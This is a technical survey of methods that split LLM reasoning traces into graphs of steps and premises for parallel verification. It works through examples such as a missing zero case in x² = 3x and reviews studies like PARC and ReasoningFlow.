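# Splitting Long Reasoning Traces into Graphs of Steps for Parallel Checking

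## Reasoning traces, steps and the errors a checker looks for

Large language models usually write out their working before they answer a hard question. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run from a few lines for a school sum to many pages for an olympiad problem. A verifier, which may be a model, a program or a person, can check the trace as well as the final answer. Long traces are hard to verify in one reading, so some methods split the trace into small pieces, record which pieces rely on which, and judge them separately, often at the same time.

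*Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of steps. Its verifier runs on every prefix of the sequence and returns the position of the first faulty step, or ∞ if it finds none. A step is the smallest piece that a method treats as one claim with its justification, and the boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens (word fragments). They first cut the traces at blank lines, but this produced too many small steps for human annotators, so they grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace.

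Reading the trace is useful even when the answer can be compared with a key, because a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Two errors can cancel out, or a model can guess. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students graded solutions by two models of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems. The graders found sound reasoning in 49.6% of the 117 solutions with correct answers. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they found it in none of the 13 solutions with correct answers.

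Newer models look better, at least by a more lenient standard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the false step was harmless because the model corrected it, it was in a side remark, or the answer did not depend on it. The other two reached the right answer through a faulty argument. In one, the model was asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin falls when a mute is put on the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency falls because of the added mass. The two studies' results differ partly because Guo's graders rejected unjustified leaps, while Yeadon's counted an omitted proof as an error only if the claim itself was false.

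Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, applied another standard, whether the model had used the skill that the problem was meant to test. Their automatic judge found shortcuts behind 8.2% of the credited answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.1% of those of GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. Some of these shortcuts are logically sound. One model, asked to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, estimated their size and searched nearby numbers. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, any six primes with that product must be the right ones. Other shortcuts fail as arguments because the model recalls a likely answer, checks that it meets one condition, and never rules out the alternatives. Every line of such a solution can be true, so ordinary step-level error detection may miss it, as Ren and colleagues point out. Their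 shortcut rates are rough, since the judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had labeled and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had labeled clean.

In a whole-trace check, a verifier receives the problem and the complete trace and gives one judgment. In a local check, it judges one step or a block of several steps. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Graph of Verification* that how much of the remaining trace the verifier sees is a separate choice. Guo and colleagues' checker judges a single step with the entire solution in view, including later steps. Yeadon and colleagues also tried step-by-step checks that hid everything after the step in question. Still narrower designs show only what the step relies on, so the verifier needs a record of which steps depend on which.

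### Steps, premises and the dependency graph

In a small example problem, Ana buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $3 each, and pays with a $20 bill. How much change does she get? A model might write four steps to solve this.

| Step | Claim | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notebooks cost 3 × 4 = 12 dollars | the problem |
| 2 | The pens cost 2 × 3 = 6 dollars | the problem |
| 3 | Together they cost 12 + 6 = 18 dollars | steps 1 and 2 |
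| 4 | The change is 20 − 18 = 2 dollars | step 3 and the problem |

The last column lists each step's premises, which are the earlier steps and facts given in the problem that it relies on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) require the set of earlier steps used as premises to be sufficient to verify the step and minimal, so that the step cannot be verified if any of them is removed. Step 1 is therefore not a premise of step 4, because the change depends on the price of the notebooks only through the total in step 3.

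The dependency graph has an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it, so here the arrows are 1→3, 2→3 and 3→4. The graph must have no cycles, because a step that relied on itself, even indirectly, would have no support. Any graph without cycles has a topological order, a list in which each step comes after all its premises. Ana's sum has two such orders: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Steps 1 and 2 can swap places because neither depends on the other, so two verifiers can check them at the same time.

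One way to verify a trace is to check each step only after approving its premises. For Ana's sum, that takes three rounds: steps 1 and 2 together, then step 3, then step 4. A conditional check instead assumes the premises are true and tests only whether the step follows from them, so all four checks can start together. The results then have to be combined along the graph's arrows. Under Fang and colleagues' rule, a derived step holds if all its direct premises hold and the verifier accepts the inference from them. Both approaches depend on a correct graph, and extracting premises from free text can introduce errors.

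### Native and accumulation errors

Suppose step 2 had read 2 × 3 = 5. This is a native error because the mistake is in the step itself. If the model reasons correctly from there, step 3 gives 12 + 5 = 17 and step 4 gives 3 dollars in change. Both results are wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call these steps accumulation errors because each is valid in itself but has at least one wrong premise. Conditional checks fail step 2 and pass steps 3 and 4. Following the arrows from step 2 then identifies every step that depends on the error.

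The distinction matters for repair because the trace has three wrong lines but only one mistake. In real traces, an error can carry over into many later steps. *FoE* (2026) models this spread as a forest, in which an error's parent is the nearest earlier error whose wrong value, assumption or rule it reuses. The paper also reports that models' later "corrections" often reword a passage but keep the wrong value.

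Human experts find it easier to agree on whether a trace contains an error than on where the error begins. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on whether there was an error 85.9% of the time, but named the same first faulty step only 43.4% of the time. Much of the discussion concerned exploratory passages, where a model tries an idea and drops it. Any test that scores a verifier on finding the exact step therefore relies on uncertain labels.

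### A global error: the missing case in x² = 3x

Global errors are faults in the argument as a whole. A proof may omit a case, use a word in two senses, or prove a different statement from the one required. If the question about Ana had asked how much she spent, all four steps of her sum would still be true, but the answer, 2 dollars, would be wrong.

An omitted case shows best how such an error can slip past local checks. The task is to find all real numbers x with x² = 3x, and a model writes:

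1. Assume x > 0. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
2. Assume x < 0. Then x² is positive and 3x is negative, so there is no solution.
3. Therefore x = 3 is the only solution.

The equation has two solutions, 0 and 3, because it factors as x(x − 3) = 0. The trace omits 0. Yet step 1 is valid, since dividing by x is allowed when x is positive, and 3 does satisfy the equation. Step 2 is also valid. Neither step relies on the other, so their checks can run in parallel, and both pass.

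The outcome now depends on how the verifier checks step 3. It might substitute the answer into the equation. Since 3² and 3 × 3 both equal 9, the step passes. But substitution can show only that a proposed solution works, not that the solver found every solution, a limit that *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls the completeness blind spot. The verifier might instead check whether step 3 reports its premises correctly. Step 1 found the solution 3 and step 2 found nothing, so the combined answer is 3 and the step passes again.

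The verifier finds the error only if it checks whether the cases cover every real number. Step 1 shows that any positive solution equals 3, and step 2 shows that no solution is negative. Step 3 makes a claim about every real number, which follows from the first two steps only if every real number is either positive or negative. That premise is false because zero is neither. A verifier that states the premise explicitly will reject step 3. Otherwise, it will approve a wrong answer even after checking all three steps carefully.

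On a strict reading, step 3 does not follow, and a sufficiently demanding conditional check catches the error. The error is global because it is an omission. No line of the trace mentions zero, and to notice this the verifier must compare the list of cases with the task, which asks about all real numbers. If the model had written "every real number is positive or negative" as a separate step, the same mistake would have been a native error and easy to spot. Whether a local check has a false statement to find can therefore depend on how the trace is written and how a method splits it.

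*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares several prompts for checking proofs. It describes a case in which one prompt led the verifier to invent a justification missing from the proof and accept it. A prompt built around repairing the proof revealed that its case analysis was incomplete.

### Why split a trace at all

The usual reason for splitting a trace, despite the risk of hiding such faults, is that verifiers do worse on long inputs. He et al. found that models asked to critique a whole trace did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than at 1,000 to 3,000. Reward models that scored the trace section by section performed consistently across lengths but worse overall. All of these verifiers date from early 2025 or before, and even the best did poorly. People also struggle with long traces. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants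 called them repetitive and overloading, and several could not follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions.

Studies disagree about why long inputs hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve every relevant fact. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) attributes most of the harm, at least for looking up facts, to statements that compete with the evidence. A small model given 32,000 tokens of neutral filler still found the right value almost every time. When the filler was made of statements in the same form as the evidence, some of them giving a rival value, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Liu tested this on only one synthetic retrieval task, with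 models of at most 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, and Liu leaves open the possibility that length itself hurts reasoning. Reasoning traces contain many near-copies, such as abandoned attempts, old values of a variable, and the same equation before and after a correction. If competition is the problem, showing the verifier only the premises of a step should help more than just shortening the text.

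There is also evidence that models can recognize their own errors when they see the faulty steps in isolation. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write formal proofs that a program could check. The models often wrote inferences that they rejected when they saw the same inferences alone.

But *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) warns that a piece checked without its context can fail spuriously, and keeps the full solution in view for that reason. In Yeadon and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step checking did slightly worse than whole-trace checking, with a balanced accuracy of 0.614 against 0.637. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty traces caught and the share of clean ones passed, and 0.5 is chance. However, the comparison changed several things at once.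 The step-by-step verifier could not see later steps, and a single alarm was enough to reject a trace, so long traces had more chances of being rejected by a false alarm.

A second reason to locate errors is that the model can then repair them. If a complete trace is only marked "wrong", the model has to start over. *VeryTrace* (2026) gives the example of a report that a step's computation yields 42 while the trace records 35, which lets the model revise that region alone. The dependency graph also shows which other steps the revision could affect. If Ana's step 2 changes, steps 3 and 4 need to be checked again, but step 1 does not.

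Guo and colleagues measured how long the model QwQ-32B took to check their whole set of solutions. One judgment per solution took 8.04 hours, step-by-step checks in sequence took 23.78, and the same checks in parallel took 9.88. Running the checks in parallel saved most of the added time but no money, so the estimated cost still rose from $0.84 to $2.18. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) also sends chunks of a proof to parallel reviews, and reports better error detection than a single pass over the whole proof.

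Judging single steps predates these graphs and comes from model training. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 used process supervision, which rewards models for good intermediate steps as well as for good answers. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, both showed that such rewards can stabilize training and improve results. Verifiers trained on step labels typically learn from traces cut off at the first wrong step, so their training data leaves out the accumulation errors that follow it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies a verifier's step scores to get a score for the whole trace. Each step score is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps are, so twenty steps at 0.98 each give a trace score of about 0.67.

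A product of step scores treats a trace as sound when each step is sound, but training on steps alone can produce traces that contradict themselves even though each line is plausible. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models rewarded only for their process often produced such traces. When the final answer counted for a tenth of the reward, a measure of valid traces rose from 0.22 to 0.60, though the sample was only 45 questions.

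Four passed checks and a glance at the question are enough to confirm the answer about Ana's change, but the answer to x² = 3x can still be wrong after three passed checks. Research-length proofs have hundreds of steps, and no one can tell at a glance which of these two cases they resemble. When every piece passes, what we can conclude about the whole depends on what each check tests, whether the graph is right, and conditions that theory can state exactly.

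## Turning a written trace into a graph of steps

Models rarely mark where one step ends and the next begins, or which earlier lines a step relies on. A method has to recover these boundaries and dependencies from the text before it can give a verifier one step with its premises.

### Cutting the text

The simplest rule is to cut at every blank line, but this gave He and colleagues too many small pieces. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, explain that models also use blank lines for layout, for instance inside a single formula. They therefore merge neighboring pieces using marker words. To choose these words, they counted the first words of the pieces in a large collection of traces and picked by hand the frequent ones that tend to open a new step. Each model family needs its own list. "So" and "but" were common in all three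 families they examined, while "therefore" was frequent in Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek models but less so in GPT-OSS, which often opened a step with "need".

A model can also split the trace. When Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, asked models to split whole traces, some pieces no longer matched the original wording and others ran to more than 10,000 characters. They now first split the trace by rule, cutting only at blank lines with a period before them and a capital letter after them. A model then divides each chunk into sentences or parts of sentences. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two pieces, because the first half states a result and the second announces a plan. This distinction matters for checking because a plan is neither true nor false. Lee and colleagues found that 24% to 51% of the errors that process reward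 models, which score single steps, flagged were in plans or in comments such as "This is confusing."

*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of a step by defining it as a set of premises, one primitive operation and one result. In step 3 of Ana's sum, the premises are 12 and 6, the operation is addition, and the result is 18. But the definition also counts applying a named lemma as one primitive operation, so a single step can still hide a lot of reasoning.

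### Premises declared by the writer

The most direct way to get the arrows is to have the model write them down. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a format for this called Natural Program. The model numbers the facts in the question, then numbers each step and cites the facts and earlier steps it uses. If the question about Ana yields four numbered facts, the step that adds the two prices would begin "#7 (by #5 #6)". The verifier receives only the step and the premises it cites, so it can also catch a step that uses information from anywhere else. A step may use common knowledge without citing it, such as the fact that November has 30 days, but the verifier should still reject a step that gives November 29 days.

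Ling, Fang and colleagues developed the format because checking whole traces had failed. They had GPT-3.5-turbo check 50 sound and 50 faulty traces from each of six datasets. Without examples in the prompt, it accepted at least 96% of the sound traces in every dataset but caught at most 6% of the faulty ones. They suspected that irrelevant premises caused the errors. The model is long out of date, but later methods still give each check only the premises it needs.

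In the DAG-MATH format, from Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, each step gives its justification first, then its premises, then its conclusion. For example, one of their problems involves the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k. In step 4 of the solution, the justification is that a logarithm needs a positive argument, the premise is step 1, which contains the equation, and the conclusion is that x > 1.

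They use the graphs to check whether a solution contains unnecessary steps. A graph is logically closed if every step except the final answer is used by at least one later step. Since the graph has no cycles, the arrows from every step in a closed graph eventually lead to the answer. The perfect reasoning rate is the share of solutions that are both closed and correct. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 52.4% of answers right, but its perfect reasoning rate was only 17.0%. With its thinking mode on, the figures were 64.0% and 35.9%.

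Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues read the gap as a sign that models often find answers by search instead of rigorous inference, but their worked example suggests that it can also have other causes. In a correct 33-step solution about the area of a heptagon, eight steps had no successor. Two stated the order of points on a line, which later steps used without citing it. Four were side comments. Only the remaining two came from an abandoned strategy, when the model had computed areas for one method and then switched to coordinates. None of the eight was an error, and the measure would not have detected one, because it assumes that every step is correct. Other tools are needed to find step errors.

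If the writer declares the premises of each step, an incomplete list is a defect in the solution, and the verifier can send it back. If another model extracts the premises later, the omission may be the extractor's mistake, and the verifier may reject a sound solution. Pseudo-formal proofs take declaration further by restating an argument as blocks with explicit premises. But most traces are ordinary text, which Mukherjee and colleagues object that Natural Program cannot handle because it requires a particular style of writing.

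### PARC: finding the premises afterwards

Mukherjee and colleagues start from an ordinary trace and add the premises of each step, calling the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. They require the premises to be sufficient and minimal, and define this with a function F, which is 1 if a verifier can confirm a step from a given set of earlier steps and 0 if it cannot. For a step s with premise set P, F(s | P) = 1, and removing any premise from P changes the value to 0.

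The minimal set depends on how much work F allows in one judgment. If the verifier may redo Ana's whole sum from the question, it can confirm step 4 without any earlier step, so the set would be empty. If it may make only one inference, it needs the total from step 3. There may also be more than one minimal set. If a trace states the total twice, for example, either statement will do. In such cases, Lee and colleagues link to the original statement.

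Mukherjee and colleagues tried two ways to find the premises of each step. In the first, a model receives the question, the trace so far and the current step, and lists all the premises at once. In the second, the model decides separately for each earlier step whether it is a premise of the current one, so a trace of 20 steps takes 190 queries instead of about 20.

They scored both by precision, the share of the named premises that are right, and recall, the share of the right premises that the model named. GPT-4o had these results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

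| Traces | All at once: precision / recall | Pair by pair: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 89% / 94% | 75% / 99% |
| Wrong final answer | 85% / 95% | 68% / 93% |
| Errors inserted on purpose | 83% / 95% | 67% / 79% |

Asking the model about each pair of steps separately cost more and lowered precision in every row. The model often mistook an indirect dependency for a direct one. An example would be saying that Ana's change depends directly on the price of the notebooks.

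With the all-at-once method, GPT-4o averaged 86% precision and 94% recall on GSM8K across all three kinds of trace. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, it averaged 69% precision and 90% recall. Smaller models did much worse. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 56% precision and 60% recall on MATH. All the models tested date from 2024.

These scores measure agreement mainly with another model. For their dataset, PERL, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four collections. From each collection they kept 50 traces with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones, and had GPT-4o insert errors into the correct ones. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premises in four and the error labels in five. The faulty premise sets usually contained an extra step.

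#### Why a missed premise does more harm

In Ana's faulty sum, step 2 gives 5 instead of 6. If the extractor misses the arrow from step 2 to step 3, the verifier has no source for the 5 in step 3. It may reject step 3 as unsupported, although the model reasoned correctly from what it had. Or it may approve the addition, and steps 3 and 4 both pass as correct because nothing connects step 3 to the mistake. An unnecessary premise usually just gives the verifier one more line to read. For this reason, Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall the most important score.

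Unnecessary arrows have drawbacks, however. If the extra premise is wrong, the graph will show a sound step as depending on an error it never used. And where a method checks steps only after approving their premises, an extra arrow can delay a check needlessly.

#### Marking the errors

Once the premises are identified, a model checks each step for a mathematical error in the step alone, then judges whether the step is consistent with its premises. A step that fails either check has a native error. A depth-first search then follows the arrows from step to step and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has an incorrect premise. This search needs no further model calls. In Ana's faulty sum, it marks steps 3 and 4.

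Mukherjee and colleagues report that PARC identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than a verifier that saw the whole trace up to the step being checked. The full results vary more widely. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH. The gains came from faulty traces. GPT-4o raised more false alarms on MATH traces with correct answers, where its accuracy dropped from 98.6% to 91.8%.

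Detection improved most for accumulation errors. In GSM8K traces with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13.2% of these errors with the full context and 44.9% with PARC. Part of this gain may come from searching the graph rather than from hiding irrelevant text, because the baseline had to recognize an accumulation error in a single judgment, while PARC derived it from the graph. Better premises would have helped only a little. When GPT-4o received the reference premises for MATH instead of its own, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 76.8%, and the largest such gain on any of the four collections was about 3.5 points.

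### Long traces and uncertain arrows

Showing a model all the earlier steps takes a lot of compute when a trace has hundreds of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead give the model a shorter list of possible premises, made up of the steps on the path from the start to the latest step and the last steps of some other branches. They report that this list covers most of the dependencies they observed. But the method cannot recover an arrow from the middle of an earlier branch. If a model proves a useful lemma halfway through a failed attempt and returns to it much later, the graph will lack the arrow from that lemma.

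*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with doubtful arrows by giving each arrow a weight. Its method, CRAFT, generates five traces for the same problem and has a model turn each into a graph, with a confidence score for every arrow. An arrow's weight in one trace is 0.7 times this confidence plus 0.3 times the word overlap between the two steps. CRAFT averages the weights over the five traces, counting zero where the arrow is absent, and drops arrows whose average is below 0.3. An arrow found in only one trace averages at most 0.2, so CRAFT always drops it.

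Merging traces can also create cycles, for example when one trace derives A from B and another derives B from A. CRAFT breaks a cycle at its weakest arrow, sorts the remaining steps so that premises come first, and writes a new trace in that order. This builds a consensus solution and does not verify any of the original traces, so CRAFT can lose a correct but unusual argument or keep a mistake that several traces share.

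### Labels for steps and arrows

Arrows linking each step to its premises work well for a tidy solution, but reasoning traces also contain planning, doubt, repetition and changes of approach. ReasoningFlow captures these with eight labels for the model's text, and has one more for the problem statement.

| Label | Function of the text |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier text |
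| Planning | Announces what comes next |
| Reflection | Comments on earlier text or expresses doubt |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge, such as a theorem |
| Restatement | Repeats earlier text without adding to it |
| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false |
| Example | Illustrates a general idea |
| Conclusion | Proposes an answer to the problem |

Each arrow has one of 14 labels. An "infer" arrow goes from a premise to its result and matters most for checking. Other arrows connect a plan to its execution, a claim to a comment on it, or an abandoned plan to its replacement. An "attack" arrow goes from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. A "support" arrow connects two independent derivations of the same result, which count as evidence for each other. Restating a result adds no evidence.

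All arrows run forward in the text, and a step can have several premises. In a tree, each step could have only one premise, so the total in Ana's sum could not depend on both prices. Lee and colleagues calculate that they would have to remove about 42.6% of their arrows to get a tree with no crossing arrows, the kind linguists use for ordinary prose.

They applied the scheme to 1,260 traces by five models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating questions. On average, reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. Earlier studies had concentrated on checks of the complete answer, most of which confirm it. Checks of intermediate steps were more useful. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that models commented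 on favorably were correct, compared with 45.6% of those they commented on unfavorably.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each step was correct. The researchers reviewed 153 errors it had flagged and found that 61% were clear errors and another 19% were partial errors.

### Which steps support the answer

Many errors occur in parts of the trace that the model later abandons. A program can find the steps that matter by starting at the final answer and following the arrows backward. Any step it does not reach has no recorded role in the answer. By this test, 79.6% of the faulty steps in Lee and colleagues' reasoning-model traces were unused. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and the remaining 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct. On the same competition problems, the unused share was 64% for GPT-OSS-120B and 89% for DeepSeek-R1.

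A verifier that rejects a trace for any error will reject many traces for mistakes that did not affect the answer. Checking only the steps that support the answer avoids this and saves work. But it is safe only if the graph is complete, because a missing arrow can make a step that the answer needs look unused. Lee and colleagues examined 30 supposedly unused steps by hand and found that three looked unused only because of a missed arrow. In most of the others, the model had changed strategy or corrected itself.

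The heptagon solution shows how a search backward from the answer can miss a needed step. Adding lengths along a side is valid only if the points lie in the stated order, but no arrow connected the step stating that order to the sums, so the search would skip it. Skipping it was harmless here because the order came straight from the problem. If the model had copied the order incorrectly, the verifier would never have checked that step.

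Dead ends need particular care. In the solution to x² = 3x, the claim that no other solutions exist depends on the case x < 0, which can look like an abandoned branch because it produces no solution. An extractor that connects only the steps that contributed a value to the answer would leave this case unchecked. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues describe a similar bias in their models, which tend to cite numerical results more readily than qualitative facts.

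A proof by contradiction begins with a statement that the writer expects to be false. A verifier that judges this assumption by itself will report an error, when it should check whether the contradiction follows from it. ReasoningFlow's labels separate these cases from ordinary mistakes. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction, and 2,514 in which a model worked through alternative assumptions.

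The verifier can usually check a repeated statement once, with later uses pointing back to the original. It must still confirm that each copy is accurate. If Ana's total is 18 in one line and 19 when the model returns to it, the copy has introduced an error.

### Larger nodes and levels

A graph with one node per sentence quickly becomes unwieldy. In ReasoningFlow, the model QwQ-32B's traces on competition problems averaged 456 nodes. Zhang, Li and colleagues shorten their graphs by merging linear runs of steps, where each step leads only to the next, into "super-nodes". In Ana's graph, steps 3 and 4 form such a run and would become one node. Steps 1 and 2 would stay separate because both lead to step 3.

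Zhang, Li and colleagues use the smaller graphs to compare two solutions that both have correct answers. To judge the overall organization, a model reads a short summary of each super-node, with notes on where the reasoning branches and merges. To judge the individual steps, it reads the full text along the main path from the start to the answer. It compares efficiency and soundness at both levels, then repeats the comparison with the solutions in reverse order. The researchers trained a reward model on about 103,000 consistent preferences to score new traces. When the reward model picked the best of 16 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for the better of two existing reward models.

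The trained model takes plain traces as input, so the graphs affect it only through the preferences used to train it. Looking for errors in super-nodes would require fewer checks, but flagging a super-node would not show which of its steps was wrong.

Other graphs arrange their nodes in levels. ReasoningFlow has an arrow from a broad plan to its parts, and TRUST, a system for sharing checks among people and models, uses five levels. For a hard proof, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues recommend making each node a lemma rather than a single algebraic step. Their example is a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a sequence of positive integers in which every term has at least three proper divisors, and each term after the first is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. The task is to find all possible first terms.

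A model might prove which numbers stay the same under this rule and then present them as the full answer. But 72 also works, because its three largest proper divisors, 36, 24 and 18, add up to 78, and 78 then repeats forever since 39 + 26 + 13 = 78. The lemmas in the incomplete proof are sound, but its conclusion is wrong. The graph of a complete solution has a separate branch for numbers like 72. A graph extracted from the incomplete proof lacks that branch, and nothing in the graph shows that it is missing. The verifier has to check whether the last step covers every possible first term, just as it had to check for zero in x² = 3x.

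### Agreement with human readers

ReasoningFlow offers the most detailed comparison between extracted and human graphs. Four of its authors labeled 31 traces, two working independently on each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the arrows. So people can apply the scheme consistently, at least if they helped design it and start from the same division into steps, which one author had made in advance.

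Models do less well. On the same traces with the same cuts, the best model at drawing arrows, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, reached an alpha of 0.677 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.646. Some of the shortfall comes from labels, because an arrow between the right steps counts as wrong if its label is wrong. These errors might matter less for a verifier that needs only each step's premises.

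When a person corrected the model's finished graphs instead of drawing new ones, the F1 score was 0.869. A person who starts from the model's graph is likely to leave doubtful arrows in place, so the higher score does not mean that the model had improved. Lee and colleagues expect lower agreement with graphs drawn from scratch. Labeling all 1,260 traces cost about $2,600 in model fees, or roughly $2 each.

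The effect of splitting errors on the arrows between steps is less certain. Where people and models split a trace differently, one had almost always divided a sentence that the other left whole. Lee and colleagues judged from examples that the overall structure stayed the same, but they did not quantify this.

For the other methods, the evidence about arrows is more indirect. Human experts agreed with 90% of the preferences in a sample from Zhang, Li and colleagues, but this tests the final comparison, not the graph behind it. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues had people review 50 of their 2,894 reference graphs and found 49 acceptable. But the team had redrawn the arrows whenever a graph wasn't closed and kept only closed graphs, which favors graphs without loose ends. They also found that different models extracting graphs from the same solutions gave similar average closure scores, though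 the models could still disagree about individual arrows.

None of these comparisons includes a research-length proof. The human-drawn graphs cover textbook and competition-style problems, where a step usually has one or two premises and the relevant definitions are nearby.

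## What step checks can guarantee in theory

Suppose the graph is right and a verifier has passed every step. The conclusion must then be true if five conditions hold:

1. The graph has no cycles.
2. Every step follows from its listed premises.
3. The starting premises are true. These are the facts taken from the problem and any outside theorems the trace cites.
4. Assumptions stay within their scope. A step can use a result that holds only for x > 0 if the step also assumes x > 0, or if it writes the assumption into its own claim, as in "if x > 0, then x = 3".
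5. The last step rests on no open assumption and states what the problem asked for.

### When passed steps prove the conclusion

The proof is by induction over a topological order, in which every step comes after its premises. The claim is that each step is true whenever the assumptions open at that point are true. The first step can rely only on starting premises and open assumptions, and it follows from them, so the claim holds for it.

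Suppose the claim holds for every step before a given later step. That step's premises all come earlier, and because assumptions stay within their scope, the premises are true whenever the step's own assumptions are. The step follows from its premises, so the claim holds for it too. (A step of the form "if x > 0, then x = 3" needs its premises to be true only when x > 0.) Applying this argument to each step in order shows that the claim holds for the last step, which has no open assumptions and is therefore true. By condition 5, the last step is also the answer.

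If any one condition fails, every local check can pass while the conclusion is false. In a cycle, for example, one step might say that n is even because n² is even, and another that n² is even because n is even. Both inferences are valid, but for n = 3 both statements are false. A program can find a cycle without understanding the text, but only if the graph contains it. An extractor that draws arrows only from earlier steps to later ones will show one of the two statements with no support, and the verifier has to detect that.

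The second condition fails when a verifier passes a step that does not follow, such as "x = 3 is the only solution" in the trace about x² = 3x. The third fails when a trace contains a misquoted premise. If Ana's notebooks cost $4 and the trace starts from $5, the change will be wrong even if every later calculation is right. A premise can also be a theorem quoted without its conditions. A continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, but without the word "closed", the theorem would wrongly imply that 1/x has a maximum on the open interval from 0 to 1.

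A step check can miss a dropped assumption if the graph doesn't record it. Suppose a trace assumes n is even, writes n = 2k, and finds that n² = 4k² is divisible by 4. Its last step then concludes that n² is divisible by 4 for every integer n. If the graph records the premise only as "n² is divisible by 4", the last step looks like a restatement and passes, even though 3² = 9 is not divisible by 4. To guard against this, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use an acyclic graph to record which parts of a proof use which results, and a separate forest to record which assumptions each part inherits. Each part has at most one parent in the forest, so it cannot inherit conflicting assumptions. A part that uses another part's result must first show that the result's premises hold.

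The last condition fails when a trace proves the wrong statement. For example, a model asked to show that infinitely many primes end in 1 might give the classic proof that there are infinitely many primes. Every step is correct, so a verifier that never compares the last line with the question cannot detect the mismatch.

### A product of step verdicts

Guo and colleagues define a solution as correct if and only if all its steps are, and write this as a product:

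Correctness = V(step 1) × V(step 2) × … × V(step n)

Each V is 1 if the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise, so one faulty step makes the product 0. Each V is itself a product, with one factor for each type of error, such as guessing, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities. The verifier's prompt leaves out calculation errors because a program can often catch them.

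Even when every step is correct, the steps together may not support the conclusion. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people argued for opposite answers before a judge. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims whose overall implication was misleading. The opponent had to attack one of the individual claims, but none was false. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the opponent could attack the implication as a separate claim.

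The two views mostly differ over what counts as a step. By Guo and colleagues' definition, "x = 3 is the only solution" does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so its V is 0, which makes the product 0 and correctly rejects the trace. People who warn that every step can pass in a wrong trace are describing checks as verifiers actually run them, where the implication often belongs to no particular step.

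Even with a perfect V, the "if and only if" can fail in both directions. The proof about primes gets a product of 1 although it answers a different question. Guo and colleagues compare final answers with a key, which proof problems don't have. Conversely, a false line in an abandoned attempt makes the product 0. The product should therefore run only over the steps that lead to the last one, and include a check that the last step answers the question.

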